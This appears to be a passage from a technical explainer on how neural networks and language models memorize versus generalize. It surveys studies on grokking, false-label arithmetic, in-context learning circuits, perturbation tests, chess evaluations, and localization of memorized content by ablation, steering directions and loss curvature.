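concentration = sum of aⱼ⁴ / (sum of aⱼ²)²

where aⱼ is the strength of frequency component j. The value is 1 if there is only one component and 0.1 if the weights are spread evenly over ten. The neurons fell into two groups. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons with low concentration, the network forgot wrong answers but could still add. When they removed neurons with high concentration, it lost the ability to add but still reproduced the wrong answers.

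With enough weight decay, the low-concentration neurons nearly disappeared, and the network gave the true sums even for training examples with wrong labels. This is useful when the exceptions are errors, but if they were true facts, the network would be forgetting them. Farné and colleagues analyzed this conflict.

Memorizing and rule-following do not always occupy separate neurons. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained similar networks with ReLU, a common activation function, whereas Doshi and colleagues had mainly used squaring. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the networks had learned to add, but the stored wrong answers hid this in the output. Keeping only the strongest frequency inside each neuron brought accuracy on new sums close to 100%. The discarded part still fitted many of the wrong labels.

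Liu and Lu also tried to divide whole neurons into one group for the rule and another for the exceptions. This improved accuracy on new sums, but much less than filtering by frequency did, because individual neurons handled both. The rule and the exceptions could still be separated, but only by someone who already knew that the rule used frequencies.

### Exceptions built on top of the rule

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found a closer connection between memorizing and rule-following in small language models. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a false sum. Every digit of the false sum differed from the true one, so correct addition could not produce any part of it. Another model learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It had to find Adam's mentor (Drew)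 and then Drew's crush (Helen). Some of its training questions also had false answers.

Both models learned the rule before the exceptions. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the true first digit for nearly all the examples with false labels, although it had never seen their true sums. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the false answers. This order is the reverse of grokking. In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks fitted false labels slightly sooner than true ones from the start. The order therefore varies, and when a network learns something is a poor guide to whether it is a rule or an exception.

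After the models had memorized the false answers, they still computed the true ones. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to its intermediate layers, to see what answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. For addition problems with false labels, layer 2 gave the true first digit about half the time and the false one about 10% of the time. Layer 3 gave the false digit almost every time. When the researchers supplied the true first digit, the model completed the true sum.

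This could still mean that the model computes the true answer and then doesn't use it. Du and colleagues used the question about Adam to test whether memorization relies on the rule's intermediate results. A model that has memorized a false answer to the whole question could give that answer without working out that the mentor is Drew. They trained simple classifiers to detect the mentor in the model's internal state, then erased the information the classifiers had used. This made the model substantially less likely to give the memorized false answer, especially when the information was erased at layer 2. Performance fell even more on questions that required the rule.

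They also mapped the circuits for the rule and for the exceptions, and found that most of the rule's circuit was also part of the exceptions' circuit. This overlap is weaker evidence, at least for addition, because the exceptions' circuit included such a large share of the model's connections that it would have overlapped with almost any circuit. Erasing the mentor is a better test because it changes one specific intermediate result.

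The memorized false answers were not stored in a simple lookup table, which would fail if part of the question were missing. Du and colleagues disabled the attention heads that carried the most important information. In the addition model, disabling the heads that read the thousands digits badly damaged addition but affected the memorized answers less. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits mainly affected the memorized answers. This makes sense because the thousands digits largely determine the first digit of the sum, but recognizing a particular problem requires more of the digits.

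The training data gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564. Before memorization, one neuron was active whenever the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterward, it followed the same pattern, except that its activity for this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such small local changes outlier heuristics. No neuron is dedicated to an exception like this, so it can't be removed on its own by deleting a neuron.

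Although disrupting the rule damages the exceptions, the researchers could remove the exceptions without losing the rule. When they replaced the activity of the higher feed-forward layers with that of the same model before memorization, the false answers largely disappeared and the model still added correctly. This required a copy of the model from before it memorized anything, which is rarely available for a specific piece of content in a large model.

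### Recognizing a known source or working from the context

Language models can also adapt to patterns in their prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that this too can use either stored content or a general procedure. They generated sequences of ten symbols from a fixed number of random sources. Each source had its own table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and a two-layer transformer had to predict the next symbol.

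One circuit summarizes the sequence so far, identifies which training source it came from, and uses a table stored in the weights. The other, called an induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and the symbols that followed them. It needs no stored table, so it also works for sources that were not in the training data.

To test the recognition circuit, Gibson and colleagues took the summary of a sequence from one source and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from another source. The model then used the first source's table to predict the next symbol. This is direct evidence that the summary selects the stored content.

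With fewer than about 94 sources, the model memorized the tables from the start. With more, it developed the induction head first. As in modular division, the threshold depended on which solution the model learned faster. Slowing down the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and making memorization easier by telling the model which source was which raised it about tenfold. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 sources, the model later switched from the induction head to memorized tables, because they gave slightly better predictions on the training sources. Above about 7,000, it apparently could not store and retrieve the tables well enough to benefit from them. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how much longer the switch took as the number of sources grew.

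The type of circuit does not always indicate whether a model is memorizing. In a simplified network with no induction head, the recognition circuit also learned to handle new sources if it had been exposed to enough sources and its summary was large enough to hold all the probabilities. Even when the circuit uses memorized tables, it performs a learned procedure, because it has to recognize a known source from a new sequence.

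### What may not carry over to large language models

All these experiments depend on a clean division between rule and exception that ordinary language does not have. Farné and colleagues give English verbs as an example where a model needs both, because "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be stored. But "sang", "rang" and "sprang" share a pattern that works for only some verbs. For most text, nobody can write down the rule and remove it from the output, as Nanda and colleagues did with the key frequencies. Liu and Lu add that in realistic tasks, test examples often resemble training examples, so a model can do well by using shortcuts.

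Understanding a task completely does not tell us which circuit a network will learn for it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different architectures and training settings have produced different circuits for modular addition. A method that finds the rule in one model may therefore fail in another.

False sums are also unusual as memorized content because they contradict a rule the model already applies to the same input. The model can therefore store them easily by slightly changing that computation. No rule predicts the capital of France or a stranger's phone number, so a model may store such facts differently. Experiments on large models are needed to test whether these facts sit in particular parts of them.

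Large language models are also trained differently from the small networks, which saw the same examples hundreds or thousands of times and fitted all of them. Grokking in the original sense begins when a network has fitted every training example but has not yet learned the rule. A large language model never reaches that point, because it trains on far more text than it can store. It might still replace stored answers with a rule on some narrow topic, but its overall accuracy would probably not show this.

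Du and colleagues repeated one test with a larger network, using the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. This network also computed the true sum before overwriting it with the false one. But they trained it from scratch on addition alone, so it had none of the knowledge or skills that a language model gets from ordinary text. They studied only models that answer immediately, and left open how memorization works in models that write out their reasoning first.

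## Can a model's answers show whether it is recalling or working something out?

A model's answers can show that it relies partly on memorized content, but they seldom show how it reached any particular answer. Researchers test for memorization by changing a question so that the memorized answer becomes wrong, rewording it without changing the answer, or comparing familiar cases with unfamiliar ones. Language models usually do worse on the altered or unfamiliar questions, but often this is partly because those questions are harder.

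### Changing one number

Language models sometimes give the right answer to a math problem before writing any reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this on 250 school math problems in 11 languages, using three DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. When the largest model had to answer immediately, it got about a fifth of the English problems right on its first attempt. It could have worked out these answers internally or memorized them from public copies of the problems.

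One experiment changed one number in each problem that a model could answer immediately in at least one of ten attempts. For example, 3 boxes of 12 pencils with 5 pencils missing hold 31 pencils. With 4 boxes, the answer becomes 43, and a model that still gives 31 may be recalling the original answer.

The largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the edited English problems when it didn't write out its reasoning, and to 20% when it did. These figures overstate memorization, because about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before. But the model probably recalled some answers, and writing out its reasoning made it less likely to do so.

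The test is less informative about the other problems. It checked only whether the old answer appeared, so a model that gave a new wrong answer would also pass. Even a correct new answer can come from memory if the edited question is also in the training data. For example, if the question changes from 7 × 8 to 7 × 9, the model could have memorized both products from a multiplication table.

*MemoReason* (2026) reports a similar test. The researchers replaced the names and numbers in real documents with invented ones, then asked questions that required reasoning about the text. All nine models did worse than on the original documents when the replacement changed the answer, but only three did significantly worse when the answer stayed the same. This suggests that some of the models' correct answers to the original questions came from what they already knew about the real facts.

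### Rewording the question

Liu and colleagues also reworded and reordered the same problems while keeping every number. A model that calculates the answer should still get it right, while one that depends on the exact text may not. The largest model solved 81% of the reworded English problems without written reasoning and 99% with it. The smallest model solved 70% without it and 100% with it in English, but only 45% without it and 35% with it in Swahili.

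The drop to 81% probably overstates the effect of the wording, because models were tested on any problem they had solved once in ten attempts. A model might not repeat a single success even with the original text.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) justifies such tests on the grounds that a model that understands the concepts in a problem should cope with superficial changes. But a model can also store a fact in a form that works with many wordings, so passing the test does not rule out recall. Failing it does not prove recall either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers added a misleading detail to graduate economics problems without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the models had a reasoning mode. People who work through a problem can be misled in the same way, so the models may have been using a real but unreliable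 procedure.

### Memorization advantage in code models

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, applied rewording to eight open code models and 19 collections of programming tasks. They define a model's memorization advantage on a training example as

|Pr(output given the training input) − Pr(same output given a similar but unseen input)|

They could not calculate this directly because they did not know exactly what was in the models' training data. Instead, they made five increasingly altered versions of each input by paraphrasing instructions or by giving random names to more and more of a program's variables. They then measured the largest drop in performance from one version to the next, which they call sensitivity.

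For example, suppose a model scores 0.9 on the original and 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 on the altered versions. Its sensitivity is 0.5, the drop from 0.8 to 0.3. A model whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in five equal steps has a sensitivity of 0.12. The method assumes that memorized content fails abruptly once the input differs enough from the stored version, while a learned procedure gets worse gradually.

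Most models had a sensitivity below 0.4 on most code-writing tasks, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems in its training data. This supports the method, but StarCoder had also trained on CodeContest, another of the test sets, and its sensitivity there did not stand out in the same way.

Sensitivity was also surprisingly low on two collections that many researchers suspect leaked into training data. It was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of real software bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general patterns from this material. They also suggest the opposite, that a model trained on many copies of a program might recognize it even after small changes. A third possibility is that a model was already performing too poorly for the changes to lower its score. For example, a model that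 called every program vulnerable would give the same answers after the variables were renamed.

High sensitivity is also ambiguous, since a model may fail on altered inputs because it never learned the task well. Median sensitivity was 0.4 to 0.7 for writing software tests and below 0.3 for summarizing code. The gap may reflect the difficulty of the two tasks as much as the amount the models had memorized.

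### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Chess lets researchers estimate how familiar a question is without access to the training data. Players have recorded millions of games, and the same openings recur thousands of times, but most possible positions have never occurred. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used three sets of 500 positions:

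- **Familiar openings** had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- **Random play** positions came from ten random legal moves by each side. None was in the database, but they still resembled the early part of a game.
- **Random placement** positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most could hardly arise in a real game.

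The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player, measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). A move that loses less than 10 centipawns is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. The maximum loss was 1,000, and illegal moves also counted as 1,000.

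The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Familiar openings | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
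| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

(The GPT figures use a different move notation from the others, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's result for random placement includes 200 answers that hit a length limit, nearly all of which counted as illegal.)

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. When the pieces were placed randomly, the GPT models without extended reasoning chose moves that were no better than random legal moves, even when the moves they chose were legal. Their play had already declined in positions reached by random moves, so the decline does not depend only on bizarre positions.

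But the sets also differ in difficulty. Random play tends to leave pieces undefended, so a mediocre move can lose more than it would in a quiet opening. Leela Chess Zero, a chess neural network trained without human games, also had average losses ranging from 4 to 54 across the three sets, though these were far smaller than the language models' losses. Unusual positions also produce unusual lines of text, which a language model may process incorrectly before it selects a move. Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players for comparison, and they do not claim that unfamiliarity alone caused the decline.

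They consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. However, the player to move was in check in 54% of the randomly placed positions, compared with 0.4% of the openings. A player in check has to end the check, so a model that overlooks it will usually make an illegal move. In the randomly placed positions without check, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves only 0.9% of the time, so its remaining problem was mostly with check, not with how the pieces move. GPT-4o had a broader problem, since even without check its illegal moves rose from 33% after random play to 52% with random placement.

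Extended reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar openings, 85% after random play and 65% with random placement. The model used about 3,400, 11,800 and 17,000 tokens per position, respectively. Pleiss and colleagues divide each reduction by the tokens used and get 22.5%, 7.2% and 3.8% per 1,000 tokens. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

This calculation only weakly supports that conclusion. An improvement cannot exceed 100%, so with 17,000 tokens even perfect play would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. Reasoning cut the average loss most with random placement, by about 550 centipawns, compared with about 46 in familiar openings. It also eliminated illegal moves after random play, even though none of those positions was in the database. These results suggest that GPT-5 could apply the rules to new positions when it could reason through them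 first, though less reliably when the positions were very strange.

### Tracing errors in written reasoning

A model can also slip into a memorized pattern partway through an otherwise sensible calculation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, developed a method called STIM to find such patterns. It requires a searchable copy of the training text, so they used OLMo 2, one of the few capable models with fully public training data. For each token in the model's reasoning, the method works as follows:

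1. List the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point, with their probabilities.
2. Find the longest run of preceding text that occurs in the training data followed by the token the model chose. Count how often each of the 20 candidates follows that run.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the probabilities and the counts. A value near 1 means that the model's preferences closely match what usually follows those words in the training data.

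This is the local score. Two other scores use the same candidates but count how often each appears with influential words, which one score takes from the question and the other from the model's earlier reasoning. The highest of the three scores indicates the most likely source of a memorized pattern.

In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the score for the question was 0.03. The model had apparently continued a common phrase instead of counting.

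Li and colleagues applied this to four tasks, each in common and rare versions. Accuracy on school math problems fell from 82% to 26% when the problems used larger numbers, decimals or binary notation, which also made the arithmetic harder. The researchers then used other models to find the first faulty step in each wrong solution and the wrong tokens within that step. The local score was the highest of the three scores for 44 to 67% of these tokens, depending on the task and version.

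Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones in the common versions, but lower scores in the rare versions. Memorized patterns seem to help when a problem resembles the training data and hurt when it does not. The method detects errors better than chance but is far from reliable. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token.

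The scores also can't prove that the model recalled anything. After "2 + 2 =", the most common next token in the training data is presumably "4", and a model that adds correctly will predict the same token. STIM is more informative about errors, because a correct calculation would not produce them.

### Open problems in mathematics

A model cannot have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. This is evidence against recall only if the problems were really open. In late 2025, much of the help that AI gave with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős consisted of finding forgotten solutions, according to Scientific American. Forgotten solutions cannot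 explain results such as the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where they might lie, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The models could not have recalled such results, but they may have reused stored techniques. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the paper with that proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognizes a favorite trick from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and calls the solutions "deeply creative". The models had to see where the trick applied and build a new argument around it, which is strong evidence of learned procedures. We cannot tell from the proofs how the models stored the trick, or whether they would have found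 it without Sauer's papers.

### One answer, several possible processes

A correct answer may come from direct retrieval, so *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends evaluating the process that produced it. The model's written reasoning is output too, just as the answer is, so it may not show that process. If a model can answer a school math problem before writing anything, the steps it writes afterward may not be how it found the answer.

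A model can also carry out a procedure that its answers don't show. Du and colleagues found true sums inside a network that gave memorized false ones as its answers. A memorized table and a calculation can give the same answer to every one-digit multiplication, so researchers can tell them apart only by measuring or altering what happens inside the network between the question and the answer.

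## Is memorized content held in particular parts of a language model?

Memorized content is only loosely concentrated in particular parts of a language model. Switching off half a percent of a model's neurons can make it forget much of a memorized passage, but this also damages its memory of other passages. Researchers have also found a direction in models' internal activity that separates questions that need reasoning from those that need recall, but it does not show where a model stores any particular fact.

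### How to test for a location

A localization test has three steps:

1. Find components that respond to a memorized item. These may be layers, neurons or attention heads.
2. Switch them off, usually by setting their activity to zero. This is called ablation.
3. Check whether the model can still produce the item, and what else it can no longer do.

The last step is essential because recall may depend on a component that stores none of the memorized content. For example, deleting the table that converts tokens into numbers would stop a model from reciting a poem, but only because the model could no longer do anything. Researchers also switch off the same number of randomly chosen components, to check that the damage does not come from ablation in general.

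### From the last layers to scattered neurons

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) found that vision networks memorize mainly in their deeper layers, which are closer to the output, and that memorization barely affects the early layers. When the researchers reset the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training, before much memorization had occurred, the networks generalized well again.

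In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues challenged the idea that memorization happens in the last layers. They trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. They then reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them.

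The two results conflict less than they appear to. Stephenson and colleagues reverted several layers together and measured generalization, while Maini and colleagues retrained one layer at a time and measured recall of the wrong labels. If several layers hold overlapping information, changing only one may have little effect.

Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons. For each of 2,000 training images, they switched off the most important neuron (or, in some layers, the most important group of neurons, called a channel), then the next, until the network changed its answer. On average, this took 5.1 neurons for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The neurons were scattered over many layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image.

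The low count does not necessarily mean that five neurons store a label. If a photograph of a frog is labeled "truck", most of what the network has learned about frogs works against that label, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the answer. The same knowledge supports the label when a frog is labeled correctly.

*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) covers 12 language classification tasks in which transformers had to memorize incorrect labels, and finds that the layers involved also vary with the task. It suggests that different setups and definitions may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

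### Memorized paragraphs and rare words

Reciting a paragraph is harder for a language model than storing one wrong label, because it has to produce many tokens in the right order. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied such recitation in GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model completed exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 for which it got at most the first 10 tokens right.

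For memorized paragraphs, the gradients (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) were larger in the lower layers, near the input, than in the higher ones. One attention head in a low layer stood out, and it attended most to the rarest tokens in the prefix. The correlation between how common a token was and how much attention it received was −0.97.

Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. In one example, replacing the word "email" reduced the correct continuation from 50 tokens to 5, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. This is evidence about how the model recognizes a paragraph, but the text itself could be stored in a different part of the model.

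They also trained the model to stop reciting memorized paragraphs while leaving its other continuations unchanged. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked better than updating all of them, and updating a random 0.1% did not work. But a large gradient means a small change to a weight has a large effect on the loss, so these weights would be a good place to intervene even if they did not store the paragraphs.

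Hase and Bansal (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could change a fact by editing weights away from where localization methods had placed it, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores something. In the experiments on paragraphs, copying internal activity from one run of the model to another identified different components from those with the largest gradients.

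### Looking for planted content

A localization method is hard to check because nobody knows where a model stores a passage. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, addressed this by inserting new sentences in known places in the model.

They used the feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum:

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

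Here h₁ is the activity of the first neuron, which depends on the input, and v₁ is a fixed list of weights. Switching off the neuron sets h₁ to zero, which removes v₁'s contribution. Earlier work had found that increasing the activity of certain neurons made "Dublin" more likely after "The capital of Ireland is".

For each test, Chang and colleagues randomly selected 0.1% of these lists of weights. They trained only those weights on a sentence about something that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, until the model had memorized it. Then they ran five localization methods on the model, without using any information about which weights had changed.

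The best method overall learns an on-off switch for every neuron and looks for a small set that is enough to recite the sentence. It was allowed to select 0.5% of the neurons, five times as many as the researchers had planted. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, it found 82% of the planted neurons, but only about one in six of the neurons it selected was correct.

Chang and colleagues also applied the methods to passages that models had memorized during ordinary training. They switched off the selected neurons and measured how many of the remaining tokens the model still predicted correctly when given the correct text up to that point. The table shows the results for the same method, again with 0.5% of the neurons selected:

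| Model | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 68.0% | 57.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Pythia 2.8B | 86.7% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |

Switching off the same number of random neurons caused a drop of at most half a point. The selected neurons therefore mattered much more for the target passage than for the others, but they were not exclusive to it. In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap.

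This overlap could mean that the model uses the same neurons for related passages, or that the method selects too many neurons. The results on planted sentences suggest that imprecise selection explains at least part of the overlap, since most of the neurons selected there were wrong. Integrated gradients, a more cautious method, reduced the drop on other passages in Pythia 6.9B to 4.9 points, but removed only 32.3 points from the target.

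Chang and colleagues also found that switching off neurons in a single layer of GPT2-XL erased less of the target passage than switching off the same total number across many layers. The exception was the lowest layer, where switching off neurons damaged all the memorized passages. So even when a small fraction of neurons matters most, those neurons do not form a single block that a developer could remove.

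### Comparing models with and without a passage

Huang, Yang and Potts asked how much of a recited passage depends on the model having trained on it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, they continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost the same data. One copy, here called the exposed model, also received new passages, repeated at regular intervals, while the other served as the control.

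When they examined 2,000 tokens that the exposed model had memorized, the control correctly predicted about 25% of them. General knowledge of language was enough for those tokens. For the rest, the researchers copied internal activity from the exposed model into the control and checked whether the control then produced the memorized token. At each feed-forward layer, they compared three cases:

- **Baseline:** the control received activity from around the layer, but the layer itself still processed the control's own input.
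- **Input copied:** the layer also received the exposed model's input, but processed it with the control's weights.
- **Output copied:** the control received the exposed model's output from that layer, so its own weights there no longer mattered.

They calculated how much of the effect the control's weights could reproduce:

reuse = (success with input copied − baseline) / (success with output copied − baseline)

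For example, if the success rates were 10% at baseline, 40% with the input copied and 60% with the output copied, reuse would be (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 60%. They did the same for attention layers. In most layers reuse was above 50%, even though the control's weights had never been trained on the passages.

In a few low layers, reuse was only about 30%. Training on the passages had apparently changed those layers in ways that mattered for recall, so they probably store some of the memorized content. But copying activity at a single location almost never made the control produce four memorized tokens in a row, so no one location supplied the whole passage.

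Other results suggest that recitation relies on general language modeling. Models usually memorized longer stretches of ordinary text than of the same text with its tokens shuffled. Some memorized tokens depended on nearby grammar rather than on the prefix that triggered the recitation. For instance, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether targeted fine-tuning like that used by Stoehr and colleagues removes a passage. After the fine-tuning, GPT-Neo 125M still reproduced an average of 23 tokens of the passage when given the original prompt. With altered prompts that began or ended at different points in the passage, the best result for each passage averaged 36 tokens. Choosing the best of many prompts should raise the average somewhat, but the model clearly still had much of the text.

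### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three language-model studies measured different things. Stoehr and colleagues looked for weights, including those in attention heads, that strongly affect recitation. Chang and colleagues searched only the feed-forward neurons and measured which ones were needed for recall. Huang and colleagues measured where weights trained on a passage worked differently from weights not trained on it.

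These results are compatible if recitation has several parts. Low layers may use rare words to identify the passage, while neurons across many layers help produce the tokens that are hard to guess. General language modeling can produce many of the other tokens. Nobody has traced this whole process for a passage, and the detailed evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 200 million weights, so the parts may be distributed differently in larger models.

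The results are also compatible with the finding that a few neurons can account for a network's memorization of a wrong image label. A label is one choice among ten classes, while reproducing a 50-token passage takes a long series of choices, many of which the model could also make in other contexts. Maini and colleagues also showed that training can force memorization into chosen neurons, so the scattered storage in ordinary networks is not inevitable.

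### A direction for reasoning and recall

Researchers can also look for patterns of activity across many neurons at once. As a language model processes a token, its state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular combination of changes to the numbers.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning from recall. They gave models questions that mainly need reasoning, such as school math problems, and questions that mainly need recall, such as the name of a capital city. At each layer they recorded the state just before the model began to answer, and calculated

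r = average state on reasoning questions − average state on recall questions

The two groups separated clearly along this direction in all four model families tested, across subjects and in both English and Chinese. GPT-4o scored how much reasoning each question in one large set of exam questions needed. These scores had a rank correlation with the questions' positions along the direction of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the two groups.

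Hong and colleagues then changed the models' states while they answered:

new state = old state + α × r

A positive α moves the state toward reasoning and a negative one toward recall. For example, suppose the average state is (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1) for recall, so r is (2, 0). With α = 0.5, a state of (1.5, 4) becomes (2.5, 4). Erasing the direction instead would set the first number to zero, giving (0, 4).

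The researchers tuned α on separate questions. They then improved performance on reasoning questions by adding the direction and on recall questions by subtracting it. This suggests that the direction affects how a model answers and doesn't merely reflect the type of question.

However, the labels are based on what a question appears to require, so Hong and colleagues would count a published math problem as a reasoning question even if the model had memorized its answer. A stronger test would compare problems whose answers a model has memorized with new problems of the same type and difficulty.

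### Does the direction survive further training?

In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (August 2026), Nabi tested whether such a direction stays the same when a model is trained further. The answer matters for DiRL, another recent method, which finds the direction once and then uses it as a fixed guide throughout reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 400 questions from two math datasets and two factual ones. The math and factual questions had similar length distributions. At the best layer, a single direction distinguished the two types with 99.75% accuracy, about as accurately as a classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions.

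A simple classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the direction may largely detect that a question looks like a math problem. Matching the questions' lengths did not remove this difference in vocabulary.

Nabi then compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on math problems. A direction recalculated for this version still separated the questions with 99.5% accuracy, but it differed from the original. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. In the middle layers, the similarity fell as low as 0.17, or about 80 degrees.

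The old direction still overlapped substantially with the new one. Their similarity was 0.45, while two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. The model's states had also shifted overall, especially in later layers, so the change was not specific to reasoning and recall. Nabi did not test whether adding or removing the old direction would still affect the model's answers, and the result comes from one small model. But it is a good reason for developers to recalculate a direction after further training before relying on it.

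### Signals of recall and places of storage

A signal can predict recall without being where the content is stored. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained image-recognition networks to classify different kinds of memorization from the attention patterns of Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The patterns these networks use can suggest where to look for memorized content, but the paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a model is using, but not which weights contain the next token.

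The reasoning-recall direction is even less like a storage location. Hong and colleagues add the same list of numbers whether the question is about Ireland or Peru, so the list cannot supply "Dublin" for one and "Lima" for the other. Adding it may make the model more likely to use its stored facts, but the facts must come from somewhere else.

To show that a component stores a passage, researchers need evidence that training on the passage put information there and that the model uses it when reciting. The planted sentences meet this standard because Chang and colleagues chose which weights to train. For passages learned in more ordinary training, the strongest evidence is the comparison by Huang and colleagues, which identifies only a few low layers that probably hold part of the content. Ablating neurons in a finished model shows that recall depends on them, but some may help recognize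 the prefix or process language in general rather than store the passage.

This distinction affects what a developer can remove. Erasing a recall direction might make a model worse at answering all kinds of factual questions while leaving the facts in its weights. Deleting neurons can remove more of a particular passage, but current methods select many neurons that the model also uses for other content. Another approach, based on loss curvature, is meant to separate memorized content from shared procedures without first locating each passage.

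## Can loss curvature separate memorized content from shared procedures?

Loss curvature can partly separate memorized text from shared procedures. When researchers removed the parts of a language model's weights with the lowest average curvature, the model stopped reproducing most memorized passages and did about as well as before on logical reasoning. But it also got worse at arithmetic and lost many rare facts. Low average curvature seems to mean that few inputs depend on a part of the weights, so the weights for a rarely used skill can have curvature as low as those for a memorized passage.

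### What curvature measures

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. Near the end of training, the slope is close to zero in most directions, so the effect of a small change depends mainly on the curvature:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

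A direction here is a combination of changes to many weights. Suppose a network's output depends on two weights only through their sum. Raising both weights changes the loss, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. The loss is therefore curved in the first direction and flat in the second, even though changing either weight alone would change the loss.

The Hessian is a table of the loss's curvature, with a row and a column for every weight in the network. Each entry is the rate at which the loss's slope with respect to the row's weight changes as the column's weight changes. The table's eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along the corresponding direction.

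### Curvature as a memorization score

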